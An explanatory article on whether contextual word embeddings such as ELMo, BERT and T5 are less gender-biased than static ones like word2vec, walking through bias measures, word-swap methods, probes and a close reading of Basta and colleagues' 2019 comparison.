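# Are contextual word embeddings less biased than static ones, or does their bias only measure lower?

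## What does it mean to say that a word embedding is biased?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word in language software. Programs that rank documents or classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable compute with these numbers instead of the word's spelling. Software derives the numbers from large collections of text, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. Stereotypes in the text also affect the vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) ranked occupations by whether their vectors were nearer to "she" or "he" in an embedding built from Google News articles. Homemaker and nurse were among the occupations closest to "she", while maestro and skipper were among those closest to "he".

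None of these words refers to a gender by definition. Roughly, researchers call an embedding biased when it places a word that ought to be neutral closer to words for one gender than to words for the other. The closeness of "queen" to "woman" does not count as bias, because a queen is a woman.

The Google News embedding is static, meaning that it has one fixed vector for each word, regardless of the sentence the word appears in. Contextual embeddings compute a new vector each time a word occurs, using either the whole sentence or only the part before the word. Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas reported in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) that the contextual embedding ELMo scored 0.03 on a measure of gender bias, compared with 0.08 for the Google News embedding. Whether the lower score means less bias depends on how each kind of vector is produced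 and what the measure detects.

### Static embeddings

The simplest word vectors are counts of neighbouring words. In *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) count which words appear in Wikipedia within a few words of terms such as "cherry" and "digital". "Pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times and "computer" twice. Near "digital", "pie" appears 5 times and "computer" 1,670 times, and near "information" the figures are 5 and 3,325. Each word's counts form its vector, and "digital" and "information" have similar vectors because they have similar neighbours. Linguists proposed in the 1950s that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings, and all word embeddings rely on this.

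Word2vec, the software behind the Google News embedding, replaces counting with prediction. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) introduced its skip-gram version, which uses each word to predict the words around it. In the common variant that Jurafsky and Martin describe, every word starts with a vector of random numbers. When "apricot" appears next to "jam" in the text, the program makes their vectors more alike, and it makes the vector for "apricot" less like those of a few words drawn at random, such as "Tolstoy". After training, the program keeps the vectors, which usually have between 50 and 1,000 numbers each. GloVe, another common static embedding, starts from ratios of co-occurrence probabilities over the whole corpus.

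Two words can have similar vectors without ever appearing together, as long as they appear with the same other words. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", since writers mention a nurse's gender mostly when it is unusual. Counting how often "nurse" appears next to each gender word would therefore associate nursing with men. The word2vec vector for "nurse" is nevertheless closer to "female", as the stereotype has it, because it reflects all the other words that "nurse" occurs with.

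A static vector also lumps together everything a word can mean. "Mouse" has one vector for the rodent and the computer device.

### Contextual embeddings

*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) presented ELMo, a model built to deal with such cases. ELMo first makes a fixed vector from the letters of the word. One neural network then reads the sentence from left to right and is trained to predict each next word. A second network reads from right to left and is trained to predict each previous word. Both networks have two layers, and at each layer ELMo joins their internal values at the word's position. Together with the fixed vector, this gives three vectors for each occurrence of the word, which ELMo combines in a weighted sum.

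BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a different kind of network, the transformer. The words on both sides of a word influence its vector in every layer, whereas each of ELMo's two networks uses only one side. BERT learns largely by filling in blanked-out words. GPT-2 is also a transformer, but it uses only the preceding words to predict the next one.

In "The nurse said that she was tired", the word "she" can change the vectors that ELMo and BERT compute for "nurse", but not the one that GPT-2 computes. GPT-2 computes a word's vector from only that word and the words before it, and "she" comes after "nurse".

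A contextual embedding therefore has no single vector for "nurse" to put into a bias measure. A researcher has to choose which sentences and which layer to take vectors from. For example, Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, took sentences from Reddit comments and used the top layer of BERT and GPT-2 and the sum of ELMo's layers. Different sentences or a different layer could give the same model a different score.

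### Cosine similarity and the gender direction

Nearly all the measures compare vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, since frequent words would otherwise look similar to everything because of their large counts. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Jurafsky and Martin use counts of "pie", "data" and "computer" as each word's three numbers and get a cosine of 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

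The evidence of gender bias in "nurse" is the difference between its cosine with "woman" and its cosine with "man". A high cosine with "woman" is not enough, because all three words refer to people and "nurse" is fairly close to "man" too. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore work with differences. Subtracting the vector of "he" from that of "she" removes most of what the words have in common and leaves mainly gender. One pair would be unreliable, however, because the vector of a word like "man" also reflects its uses as an exclamation and a verb.

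They therefore took ten pairs of words, among them she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John. For each pair, they computed the midpoint of the two vectors and each word's offset from it, meaning its distance and direction from the midpoint. They then used principal component analysis, a standard method, to find the direction along which these offsets vary most. In the Google News embedding, a single direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten pairs, while for ten random vectors the variation was spread far more evenly across directions. They scaled the direction found from the word pairs to length 1 and called it *g*, the gender direction.

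### Direct bias

Direct bias is the average closeness of supposedly neutral words to the gender direction. If *N* is the set of neutral words and |*N*| their number, then

$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{w \in N} |\cos(w, g)|^c$$

The formula takes the absolute value of each cosine so that female-leaning and male-leaning words do not cancel out. The exponent *c* sets how strict the measure is. When *c* = 1, the formula averages the absolute values, and when *c* = 0, it counts every word with any overlap with the gender direction as 1, which might suit a setting such as college admissions where no preference is tolerable. The Google News embedding scored 0.08 on 327 occupations with *c* = 1.

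A small invented example shows the steps. Let each word have only two numbers:

- "she" is (0.5, 0.6) and "he" is (−0.5, 0.4), so their difference is (1.0, 0.2).
- "woman" is (0.5, 0.7) and "man" is (−0.5, 0.9), so their difference is (1.0, −0.2).

The differences agree in the first number and disagree in the second. Principal component analysis returns the first axis, *g* = (1, 0), which accounts for 96% of the variation. Now take three occupations, each with a vector of length 1:

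| Word | Vector | Cosine with *g* |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| engineer | (−0.28, 0.96) | −0.28 |
| teacher | (0, 1) | 0 |

Direct bias with *c* = 1 is (0.6 + 0.28 + 0) / 3, or about 0.29. With *c* = 0 it is 2/3, because two of the three words have some gender component.

Real scores are much smaller, partly because real vectors have hundreds of numbers. Two random directions in 300 dimensions, the size of the Google News embedding, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046. In 1,024 dimensions, the size of ELMo's vectors, the average is about 0.025. Word vectors are not random, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, a score of 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions and a score of 0.08 in 300 dimensions are not quite on the same scale.

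An embedding could also score zero on direct bias and still contain gender associations between neutral words, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call indirect bias. They found "receptionist" much closer to "softball" than to "football", although none of the three words is gendered. They then removed the gender component from "receptionist" and "softball" and recomputed the similarity. By this measure, gender accounted for 67% of the original similarity.

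### The association test

The other common measure needs no gender direction. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in 2017, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*. *X* and *Y* might be male and female first names, *A* and *B* words for career and family. For each target word *w* the test computes how much closer it is to *A* than to *B*:

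$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

The effect size is the gap between the two target sets, in units of standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the test splits the target words into two sets of equal size in every possible way and records how often the resulting gap exceeds the original one.

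On GloVe vectors, the effect size for the association of male names with career and female names with family was 1.81. The maximum is 2, as Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) noted in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the first draft of the same work. They also tested a harmless association, of flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, and got 1.50. This test serves as a positive control because the association certainly exists, so a measure that fails to detect it is not working.

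Direct bias and the effect size *d* can give different results for the same vectors. If every association *s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) shrinks by half, the gap between the target sets halves, but so does the standard deviation it is divided by, so *d* stays the same. Direct bias has no such correction, so it halves if all the cosines with the gender direction halve.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

Direct bias and the association test are intrinsic measures, which are calculated from the vectors alone. Extrinsic measures are calculated from the output of a finished system. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, illustrate the difference with coreference resolution, which means working out which person a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", the pronoun refers to the farmer.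 A system that makes this link for "he" but not for "she" works less well for women farmers, and a researcher can count such errors without examining the embedding.

Extrinsic scores usually measure a gap in performance between groups. The gap can be in recall, the share of true cases that the system finds, or in precision, the share of its positive answers that are correct. A hiring program that overlooks a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men has a gap in recall. Which gap matters more depends on the task. In hate speech detection, a missed case leaves someone exposed to abuse, while a false alarm censors a harmless post.

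An intrinsic score is easier to obtain than an extrinsic one, and people who use it to judge an embedding generally assume that it predicts the extrinsic score. This assumption is an empirical claim and does not follow from the definitions.

### Biased compared with what?

Every bias score depends on some idea of what an unbiased embedding would look like. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) define social bias as the divergence between observed associations and a set of reference associations, which the researcher must state. The reference might be an ideal, such as equal association with every group. It might also be the present state of society, such as the share of women in each occupation, or the text that the model learned from.

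The choice of reference shares can change the result completely. Suppose 75% of an embedding's gender association for "nurse" is with female words and 25% is with male words. Bommasani and Liang's usual procedure adds up the differences between these observed shares and the reference shares.

- Against equal shares, the bias is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.
- Against a workforce in which 90% of nurses are women, it is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3, and the embedding now leans less female than the reference.
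- Against a training text with the same 75–25 split, it is zero.

Direct bias and the association test both treat equal association as the standard for an unbiased embedding, which is defensible but not the only option. Caliskan and colleagues found that the gender association of 50 occupation words in GloVe correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States. This is strong bias if the standard is equal association, but mostly accuracy if the standard is labour statistics, in which case an embedding with a lower bias score might be less accurate.

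Bommasani and Liang call it a "type error" to give a contextual model one bias value, since the value depends on the text the model is processing. BERT's vectors for sentences from the *New York Times* will not show the same gender bias as its vectors for sentences from a misogynistic internet forum. A bias score for a contextual model should therefore be reported with both a reference and the text it was measured on.

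### Three explanations of a lower score

If a contextual embedding scores lower than a static one, with equal association as the reference for both, the difference could arise in at least three ways.

One is context dependence, where the association appears in some sentences and not in others. Guo and Caliskan give an example from BERT's fill-in task. BERT completed "Men excel in" with "science" and the same sentence about women with "sports". But when the sentence was about what a man or a woman is known for, it supplied "wit" for both. In the invented example above, "nurse" might have a cosine of 0.6 with the gender direction in half of its sentences and 0 in the rest. Its average would be 0.3, the same as for a word with a steady cosine of 0.3, even though its cosine is still 0.6 in half the sentences. Basta and colleagues thought that ELMo's low score "probably" came from its using different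 vectors for the same profession in different sentences.

The measure may also work less well on contextual vectors, so that the score falls even though the association that the model could use has not weakened. Suppose every word in the invented example gets a third number, 2. The gender direction stays the same, because the differences between "she" and "he" and between "woman" and "man" do not change. But all the vectors are now longer and point in more similar directions, a crowding that researchers call anisotropy. The cosine of "nurse" with the gender direction drops from 0.6 to 0.27, and direct bias drops from 0.29 to 0.13. A program that reads the first number can still tell "nurse" from "engineer" as easily as before.

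The remaining possibility is that a model with a lower score learned less of the stereotype, which would be a real improvement. Even then, the lower score might reflect the training text and have little to do with the kind of embedding. Word2vec was trained on Google News, ELMo on a benchmark collection of about 30 million sentences, and BERT on books and Wikipedia. Some evidence suggests that the choice of text matters less than one might fear. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the Google News embedding with a GloVe embedding built from web pages, and the two ranked occupations by gender in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But direct bias measures the strength of associations, and a similar order does not show that they are equally strong.

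Context dependence and weaker measurement can both lower a bias score at once. "Nurse" might lean female in only half of its sentences, and the cosine might capture only part of that lean. The model might also have learned the stereotype somewhat less strongly. So evidence for one explanation does not rule out the others, and each needs its own test. If bias depends on context, the scores of a single word should vary widely from sentence to sentence. If the measure is weak, it should also understate undisputed associations, such as flowers with pleasant words, and a probe (a small classifier trained on the vectors) should still detect the stereotype. If the model learned less of the stereotype, the probe should detect less of it too, and systems that use the vectors should make fewer stereotyped errors.

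## How does swapping words reveal gender in a vector that changes with each sentence?

Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction by first subtracting the vector of "he" from the vector of "she". In a contextual embedding, neither word has a single vector to subtract. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) write in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* that popular bias tests for static embeddings "do not apply naturally" to contextual ones.

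The usual way to isolate gender in a contextual embedding is to take one sentence, replace the gendered word with its counterpart, and subtract one version's vector from the other's. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, any difference must come from the swap. If "she" came from a sentence about a football match and "he" from one about a court case, the difference would contain gender but also everything else that distinguishes the two sentences.

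Two groups applied this idea to ELMo in 2019. Both swapped gendered words, but they differed in which words' vectors they subtracted, so their results measure different things.

### Two differences from one swap

Take the sentence "The nurse said that she was tired" and its counterpart with "he". Basta and colleagues subtract the vectors of the swapped word itself:

$$d_{\text{pronoun}} = v(\text{she}) - v(\text{he})$$

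Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, subtract the two vectors of the occupation word, which is the same in both sentences:

$$d_{\text{occupation}} = v(\text{nurse} \mid \text{she}) - v(\text{nurse} \mid \text{he})$$

The pronoun difference contains everything that separates "she" from "he" in that sentence. Part of it comes from ELMo's fixed vectors for the two words and is the same in every sentence. The rest comes from the two networks and can vary between sentences. Most of this second part should be gender, but the two words also differ in other ways, such as frequency. None of this is bias, because "she" refers to a female by definition. The pronoun difference only supplies a gender direction, and a researcher still has to measure occupation words against it, as Basta and colleagues did to obtain ELMo's direct bias.

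The occupation difference contains only the pronoun's effect on "nurse". The fixed vector of "nurse" is the same in both sentences, so it cancels out. The values from the left-to-right network also cancel out, because that network has processed only "The nurse" when it reaches the word. The difference comes only from the right-to-left network, which has already processed "she" or "he". In GPT-2, which uses only preceding words, the difference would be zero.

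A large occupation difference is not bias either. If the sentence calls the nurse "he", the nurse is a man, and a good model should register that. The subtraction also removes something that matters for bias, namely any lean that "nurse" has regardless of the pronoun. In the invented example from the previous section, "nurse" had the vector (0.6, 0.8) and "engineer" (−0.28, 0.96), with the first number standing for gender. Suppose that "she" raises the first number by 0.3 and "he" lowers it by 0.3:

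| Word | Vector with "she" | Vector with "he" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.9, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.6, 0) |
| engineer | (0.02, 0.96) | (−0.58, 0.96) | (0.6, 0) |

"Nurse" leans female and "engineer" leans male, but swapping the pronoun produces the same difference in both words' vectors. A stereotype affects this difference only if the swap changes some occupations' vectors more than others, or in a different direction.

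### One component or two

Basta and colleagues randomly selected sentences containing a word from a list of gendered pairs, such as she–he and girl–boy, from a news corpus of about 465,000 lines. In each sentence, they swapped the word for its partner and subtracted one word's ELMo vector from the other's. They then ran a principal component analysis on the differences from all the sentences. One component explained far more of the variation than any other. When they used random words instead of gendered pairs, the share of variation explained declined gradually from one component to the next. ELMo therefore has something like a gender direction, even though a word's vector changes with each sentence.

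The leading component was less dominant than in static vectors. This can happen even if gender is just as strong, so it doesn't follow that ELMo is less biased, as Basta and colleagues suggested it might be. A pair of words has only one difference in a static embedding but a new one for every sentence in ELMo, and the extra variation reduces the leading component's share. In the previous section's example, the gender direction accounted for 96% of the variation in the differences (1.0, 0.2) and (1.0, −0.2). If context spread them out to (1.0, 0.5) and (1.0, −0.5), its share would fall to 80%, though the gender part would still be 1.0.

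Zhao and colleagues took 400 sentences with at least one gendered word from OntoNotes, a collection of annotated texts. They swapped the gendered words and analysed the differences between the vectors of the occupation words. Two components stood out. To interpret these components, they plotted the occupation word that the pronoun refers to in a few further sentence pairs. For example, they plotted "secretary" from "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake" and from the same sentence with "he".

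The words separated by the pronoun's gender along one component and by occupation along the other, with "lawyer" and "developer" in one group and "cashier" and "nurse" in the other. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the components "seem to represent" gender from the context and gender that belongs to the occupation word.

The two findings are compatible because one is about pronouns and the other is about occupation words. The component for the occupation's own gender matters more for a study of bias, because it suggests that ELMo retains a stereotype about "nurse" whatever the pronoun. But the evidence for it is weaker, because the subtraction would have removed any gender lean that was the same with either pronoun. The component must therefore come from differences in how the vectors for occupation words change with the pronoun, and its link to stereotypes rests on a plot of a few selected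 words.

### How well a probe detects the pronoun's gender

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much gender information reaches the occupation word's vector. They collected OntoNotes sentences in which a gendered word refers to the same person as an occupation word, as in "the engineer went back to her home". They used 539 cases for training and 62 for testing, and added a gender-swapped copy of each so that both genders were equally common. They then trained a probe, a support vector machine, to predict the person's gender from the ELMo vector of the occupation word alone.

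The probe was right for 95.1% of the male cases and 80.6% of the female ones. Guessing would give 50%, so ELMo clearly transfers gender from the pronoun to the occupation word. That transfer is a sign of competence, but the gap of more than 14 percentage points may reflect bias. Zhao and colleagues interpret the gap as ELMo representing male gender more accurately than female gender, though a probe that labeled unclear vectors as male would produce the same gap. ELMo's training text may be part of the reason, since it contains 5.3 million male pronouns and 1.6 million female ones. The test had only 62 cases for each gender, so the gap amounts to about nine sentences.

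### Template sentences

In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) put each word of the association test into short, artificial sentences instead of natural ones. These sentences, such as "This is Katie" and "There is love", are meant to add as little meaning as possible. May and colleagues then ran the usual association test on vectors for whole sentences, and called this the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). The method needs no gender direction, and it works for attributes that have no convenient opposite to swap.

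Newer models such as ELMo and BERT showed fewer significant associations than older ones. May and colleagues warned against concluding that they were less biased, because the test can confirm a bias but cannot show that none exists. Some of the results also made little sense. Associating men with mathematics and women with art should give similar results to associating men with science and women with art, but the significance levels were very different in BERT and GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2. ELMo's results for racial bias became more significant as the word lists got shorter, although longer lists should make a test more sensitive. May and colleagues suggested that the templates might not be as neutral as they look, or that cosine similarity might be a poor measure for these models.

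Another problem is that a sentence vector mixes the word of interest with everything else in the template. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the templates but took the vector of the word itself. For the association of male names with career and female names with family, the smaller of two BERT models had an effect size of −0.74 with sentence vectors and +0.67 with word vectors. Across all their tests and six contextual models, at least one kind of vector showed significant bias in 93 cases. Only the word vector showed it in 34 of these, only the sentence vector in 24, and both in 35. A researcher who used only one kind would have missed at least a quarter of the cases.

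Tan and Celis also reported how often the gender tests were significant in each model, counting each way of taking the vectors as a separate test:

| Model | Share of gender tests with a significant bias |
|---|---|
| GloVe (static) | 73% |
| GPT | 35% |
| BERT, smaller version | 32% |
| GPT-2, smaller version | 24% |
| GPT-2, larger version | 15% |
| BERT, larger version | 12% |
| ELMo | 3% |

ELMo's 3% is one test out of 34. Yet the probe of Zhao and colleagues easily detected gender in ELMo's vectors. The two results are compatible because the probe picked up the effect of an explicit pronoun, while the templates contain only a name or another test word. Tan and Celis suspected that ELMo's figure is low because the model starts from letters and so may lose the stereotypes attached to names outside its vocabulary.

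### Gender directions in later models

The standard version of BERT has twelve layers, and each gives a different vector for the same word. Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021), in *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, looked for a gender direction in each layer. They wrote a sentence with eleven gendered words and a counterpart in which all eleven had the opposite gender, hoping that so many words of one gender would make the context unambiguous. They then subtracted one sentence's vectors from the other's at every position. This combines the two approaches from 2019, because some positions hold swapped words and others hold neutral words near them.

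Bhardwaj and colleagues checked each direction by testing whether a single cut-off along it could separate 404 female words from 595 male ones. The leading component separated them well in every layer. In the middle layers the next component did about as well, but it largely overlapped with the gender direction of BERT's input vectors, so they concluded that it added little. By this test, one direction per layer was enough for BERT, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found two components in ELMo. But nearly all the test words were gendered by definition, like "baroness" and "barman", so a component that captured occupational stereotypes would not necessarily help to separate them.

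Katsarou, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Shanahan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Contextualized Embeddings*, tested T5, a transformer that Google trained on many language tasks. They took 149 sentences that began with "A man" or "A woman" and contained no other gendered word, replaced the opening with "he" and with "she", and compared the two resulting vectors. In the large version of T5, the distance between the vectors averaged 2.79 (standard deviation 0.22), and the angle between them averaged 0.68 radians, or about 39 degrees (standard deviation 0.04). Katsarou and colleagues took these small deviations as a sign that T5 has a stable gender direction.

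The figures show that "he" and "she" are about equally far apart in every sentence, but the direction from one to the other could still vary. The results for occupations are better evidence of a consistent direction. Katsarou and colleagues averaged the 149 differences to get one direction and measured nine occupations against it. In the two larger versions of T5, nurse, receptionist and homemaker were closer to "she", and programmer, engineer and surgeon were closer to "he". An arbitrary direction would be unlikely to sort them like this. In the smallest version, the occupations overlapped heavily. The larger models therefore looked more biased here, whereas Tan and Celis had found fewer significant tests in larger models.

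An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) applied the method to four chat-era language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini) in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*. For each gendered word, they took 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia and added a copy of each with the word swapped for its counterpart. Both words of a pair therefore appeared in the same 6,000 contexts, and the researchers averaged over these to get one vector per word. They then followed the procedure for static embeddings, using nine word pairs. The leading component accounted for 32–42% of the variation, and in three of the models this was much more than any other component. In Mistral-7B, gender seemed to be spread over two components.

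An and colleagues tested how much gender information the direction captures, which the earlier studies of ELMo had not done. They trained classifiers to predict whether each of 470 first names is more common among women or men. A simple classifier given a name's full vector was right for 66–77% of the names, depending on the model. A classifier given only the name's position along the gender direction was right for 68–81%. Using a random direction instead gave 47–56%, about the same as guessing. The position along the gender direction therefore held roughly as much usable information about gender as the whole vector, except in Mistral-7B, where accuracy fell from 74% to 68%.

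An and colleagues used this direction to test for stereotypes in a way that the occupation difference does not allow. Their prompts gave a person's name, then an occupation, then the name again. In these models, later words do not affect a word's vector, so the occupation could affect only the second mention of the name. In all four models, stereotypically female occupations moved the name towards the female end of the direction, and stereotypically male ones moved it towards the male end. The effect was largest for names that are common among both women and men. The sentences contained no pronouns, so the shift came from the models' association between the occupation and gender.

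### Where swapping goes wrong

English pronouns do not correspond one to one across genders. "Her" corresponds to "his" in "her car" but to "him" in "the manager thanked her". A program that always replaces "her" with "his" produces "the manager thanked his", so the difference between the original and swapped vectors reflects a grammatical error as well as gender. Swapping from male to female is easier, since "his" and "him" both usually become "her".

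Other swaps are grammatical but odd. Replacing one gendered word in "She told her husband that she was pregnant" leaves conflicting signals about gender, and replacing all of them produces a sentence about a pregnant man. The vectors may then differ because one version is unusual, which is unrelated to the gender direction. Averaging over thousands of sentences, as An and colleagues did, reduces the effect of odd cases but does not remove a consistent error such as the one with "her".

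The choice of word pairs also matters. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that the differences between gendered pairs are not parallel even in static vectors, partly because each pair carries its own biases. Adding pairs does not necessarily help, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found that it made a main direction in BERT harder to identify. Several of the samples were also small. Zhao and colleagues used 400 sentences, Katsarou and colleagues used 149 that all begin with the pronoun, and Bhardwaj and colleagues used one pair of sentences written for the purpose.

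Finally, swapping two words can reveal only a direction between two genders. An and colleagues, Katsarou and colleagues, and Tan and Celis acknowledge that their methods leave out people who are neither men nor women. Tan and Celis expect bias against these people to be worse, and harder to measure because there is less text about them. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, cites work by Manzini and colleagues that replaces pairs with larger sets of words, which could include a third gender. The obvious third pronoun in English is "they", but it is also used as a plural and often changes the verb, so the sentences would no longer differ by only one word.

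### Probes on swapped pairs and on mixed text

Swapped sentences make gender unusually easy to detect because every one contains a gendered word. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, measured how much this matters. They tested four sizes of GPT-2, BERT and Qwen2.5-7B for gender, race, religion and age. For each attribute, they wrote 340 pairs of sentences about professions, traits and activities that differed only in a marker such as "man" or "woman". They also wrote 680 unmarked sentences with words like "person". They averaged each sentence's word vectors from a middle layer and trained a linear probe to tell the two groups apart.

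Hai and Li scored the probe by its AUC, which for gender is the probability that the probe ranks a random sentence from the female group as more female than a random sentence from the male group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On swapped pairs, the AUC was 1.000 for every model and every attribute. When only 30% of 300 sentences had a marker, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. They also give the example of an audit with 100 sentences and even fewer markers, where the AUC was 0.55. With 100 sentences, guessing would typically give an AUC about 0.06 away from 0.5, so this result can't show whether the model is unbiased or the test is too small to detect bias.

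The drop from 1.000 to about 0.7 is mostly a product of the design. Unmarked sentences have no gender, so Hai and Li assigned them to the groups at random, and no probe could classify those correctly except by luck. The best possible AUC follows from comparing one random sentence from each group:

- Both sentences have a marker in 9% of comparisons, and a perfect probe ranks them correctly.
- Only one has a marker in 42% of comparisons, and a perfect probe still ranks them correctly, because the unmarked sentence falls in the middle.
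- Neither has a marker in 49% of comparisons, and the probe is right half the time.

The maximum is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245, or about 0.755, so the probes came fairly close to it. Natural wording doesn't explain the drop either. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase the templates and kept the 208 pairs that preserved their markers, the AUC stayed between 0.984 and 1.000 in the three models they tested, although the groups were only about half as far apart. Their "realistic" collection was still made of templates, and it shows what happens when most sentences have no marker, not how bias appears in ordinary writing.

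A perfect score on swapped pairs is not evidence of a stereotype either, because the average includes the vector for "man" or "woman" itself, and the probe only has to detect that word. In this respect the test is much easier than the one by Zhao and colleagues, whose probe received only the occupation word's vector.

Another of Hai and Li's experiments comes closer to measuring stereotypes. They applied the gender probe they had trained on swapped pairs to 160 sentences that mention a profession but give no hint of gender. The probe had not been trained on such sentences, yet it tended to rank professions with mostly female workers as more female than professions with mostly male workers. Its AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 depending on the model, with BERT at 0.82 and Qwen2.5-7B the highest. The direction that separates "man" from "woman" therefore also partly separates occupations by stereotype.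 The sentences covered only 16 professions, so a few unusual ones could have shifted the result considerably.

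## What did the first comparison of contextual and static embeddings find?

In a 2019 workshop paper, Basta and colleagues tested ELMo for gender bias. They derived a gender direction by swapping gendered words in sentences, then ran existing tests for static embeddings and compared the results with published figures for word2vec. ELMo looked less biased than word2vec in most of these tests, but more biased in one.

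They chose ELMo over BERT because ELMo produces one vector for each whole word, whereas BERT splits some words into pieces. They took their sentences from the same news corpus as the gender direction, and their word lists from earlier work on static embeddings. One list contained professions, and others contained the words that lean most strongly male or female in word2vec.

### Direct bias

To measure direct bias, Basta and colleagues took ELMo's vector for the profession in each sentence that mentioned one, and averaged the absolute cosines between these vectors and the gender direction. They left out sentences that also contained a word from the gendered pairs, such as "she" or "man", because that word could give the profession's vector a gender. ELMo scored 0.03, compared with the 0.08 that Bolukbasi and colleagues had reported for word2vec.

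### Clusters of gendered words

The next test came from *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which studied methods for removing gender bias from static embeddings. One method, by Bolukbasi and colleagues, deletes the part of each neutral word's vector that lies along the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg argued that this mostly hides the bias. Afterwards, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which carry the same stereotype.

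To show this, they took the 500 most female-leaning words in the Google News embedding, such as "petite" and "breastfeeding", and the 500 most male-leaning, such as "burly" and "hero". They then used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors without using labels, to split the words into two groups. The groups matched the words' original gender lean for 99.9% of the words before debiasing and 92.5% afterwards. Random groups would match for about 50%.

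The debiased embedding had a direct bias of exactly zero, so its remaining stereotypes were indirect bias. ELMo could also contain such stereotypes despite its low direct bias.

Basta and colleagues repeated the clustering with ELMo and the same word lists. They used one vector per word so that no word could fall into both groups. Each vector came from a randomly chosen sentence containing the word, and they ran the test ten times with different sentences. The groups matched the gender lean for 70.1% of the words on average, with results ranging from 69.1% to 71.3%.

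### Neighbours of professions

Gonen and Goldberg also measured a word's bias by its neighbours. For each profession, they counted how many of the nearest words lean male, then correlated this number with the profession's own male lean in the original embedding. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Basta and colleagues applied this test to ELMo, again with one random sentence per profession, and found an average correlation of 0.89 over ten runs. They compared it with 0.774 for the original word2vec embedding and 0.606 for the debiased one. The 0.774 appears to be a slip, because Gonen and Goldberg's paper gives 0.747 for professions, which would make the gap between ELMo and word2vec slightly larger.

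| Test | word2vec | Debiased word2vec | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bias | 0.08 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Clusters that match gender lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 70.1% |
| Correlation with neighbours' gender | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.89 |

Higher values mean more bias in every row. ELMo has the lowest value for clustering and the highest for neighbours. Its value for direct bias falls between those of the two versions of word2vec.

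### The abstract and the conclusion

In their abstract, Basta and colleagues describe contextual embeddings as "less biased than standard ones even when the latter are debiased". They are much more cautious in their conclusion, where they write that the study "cannot draw clear conclusions" about whether contextual embeddings increase or reduce gender bias, although the results lean towards a reduction. They add that contextual embeddings "preserve and even amplify" bias in some respects, including the neighbours of professions. They also advise researchers to emphasise the neighbour test over direct bias or clustering when evaluating debiasing methods.

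The table supports the claim in the paper's conclusion better than the one in its abstract. Clustering is the only test in the table that shows less bias in ELMo than in debiased word2vec. ELMo also measured as less biased on a classifier test, but by only about three percentage points.

Six years later, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) repeated the abstract's version in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*. Their literature review gives the scores of 0.03 and 0.08 and reports that contextual embeddings showed less bias, but it leaves out the neighbour result and the cautious conclusion.

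### An explanation without a test

Basta and colleagues say that direct bias is "probably" lower because ELMo uses different vectors for the same profession, but none of their experiments tests this explanation. They report one average over all sentences and do not show how much the cosine of any single profession varies around it.

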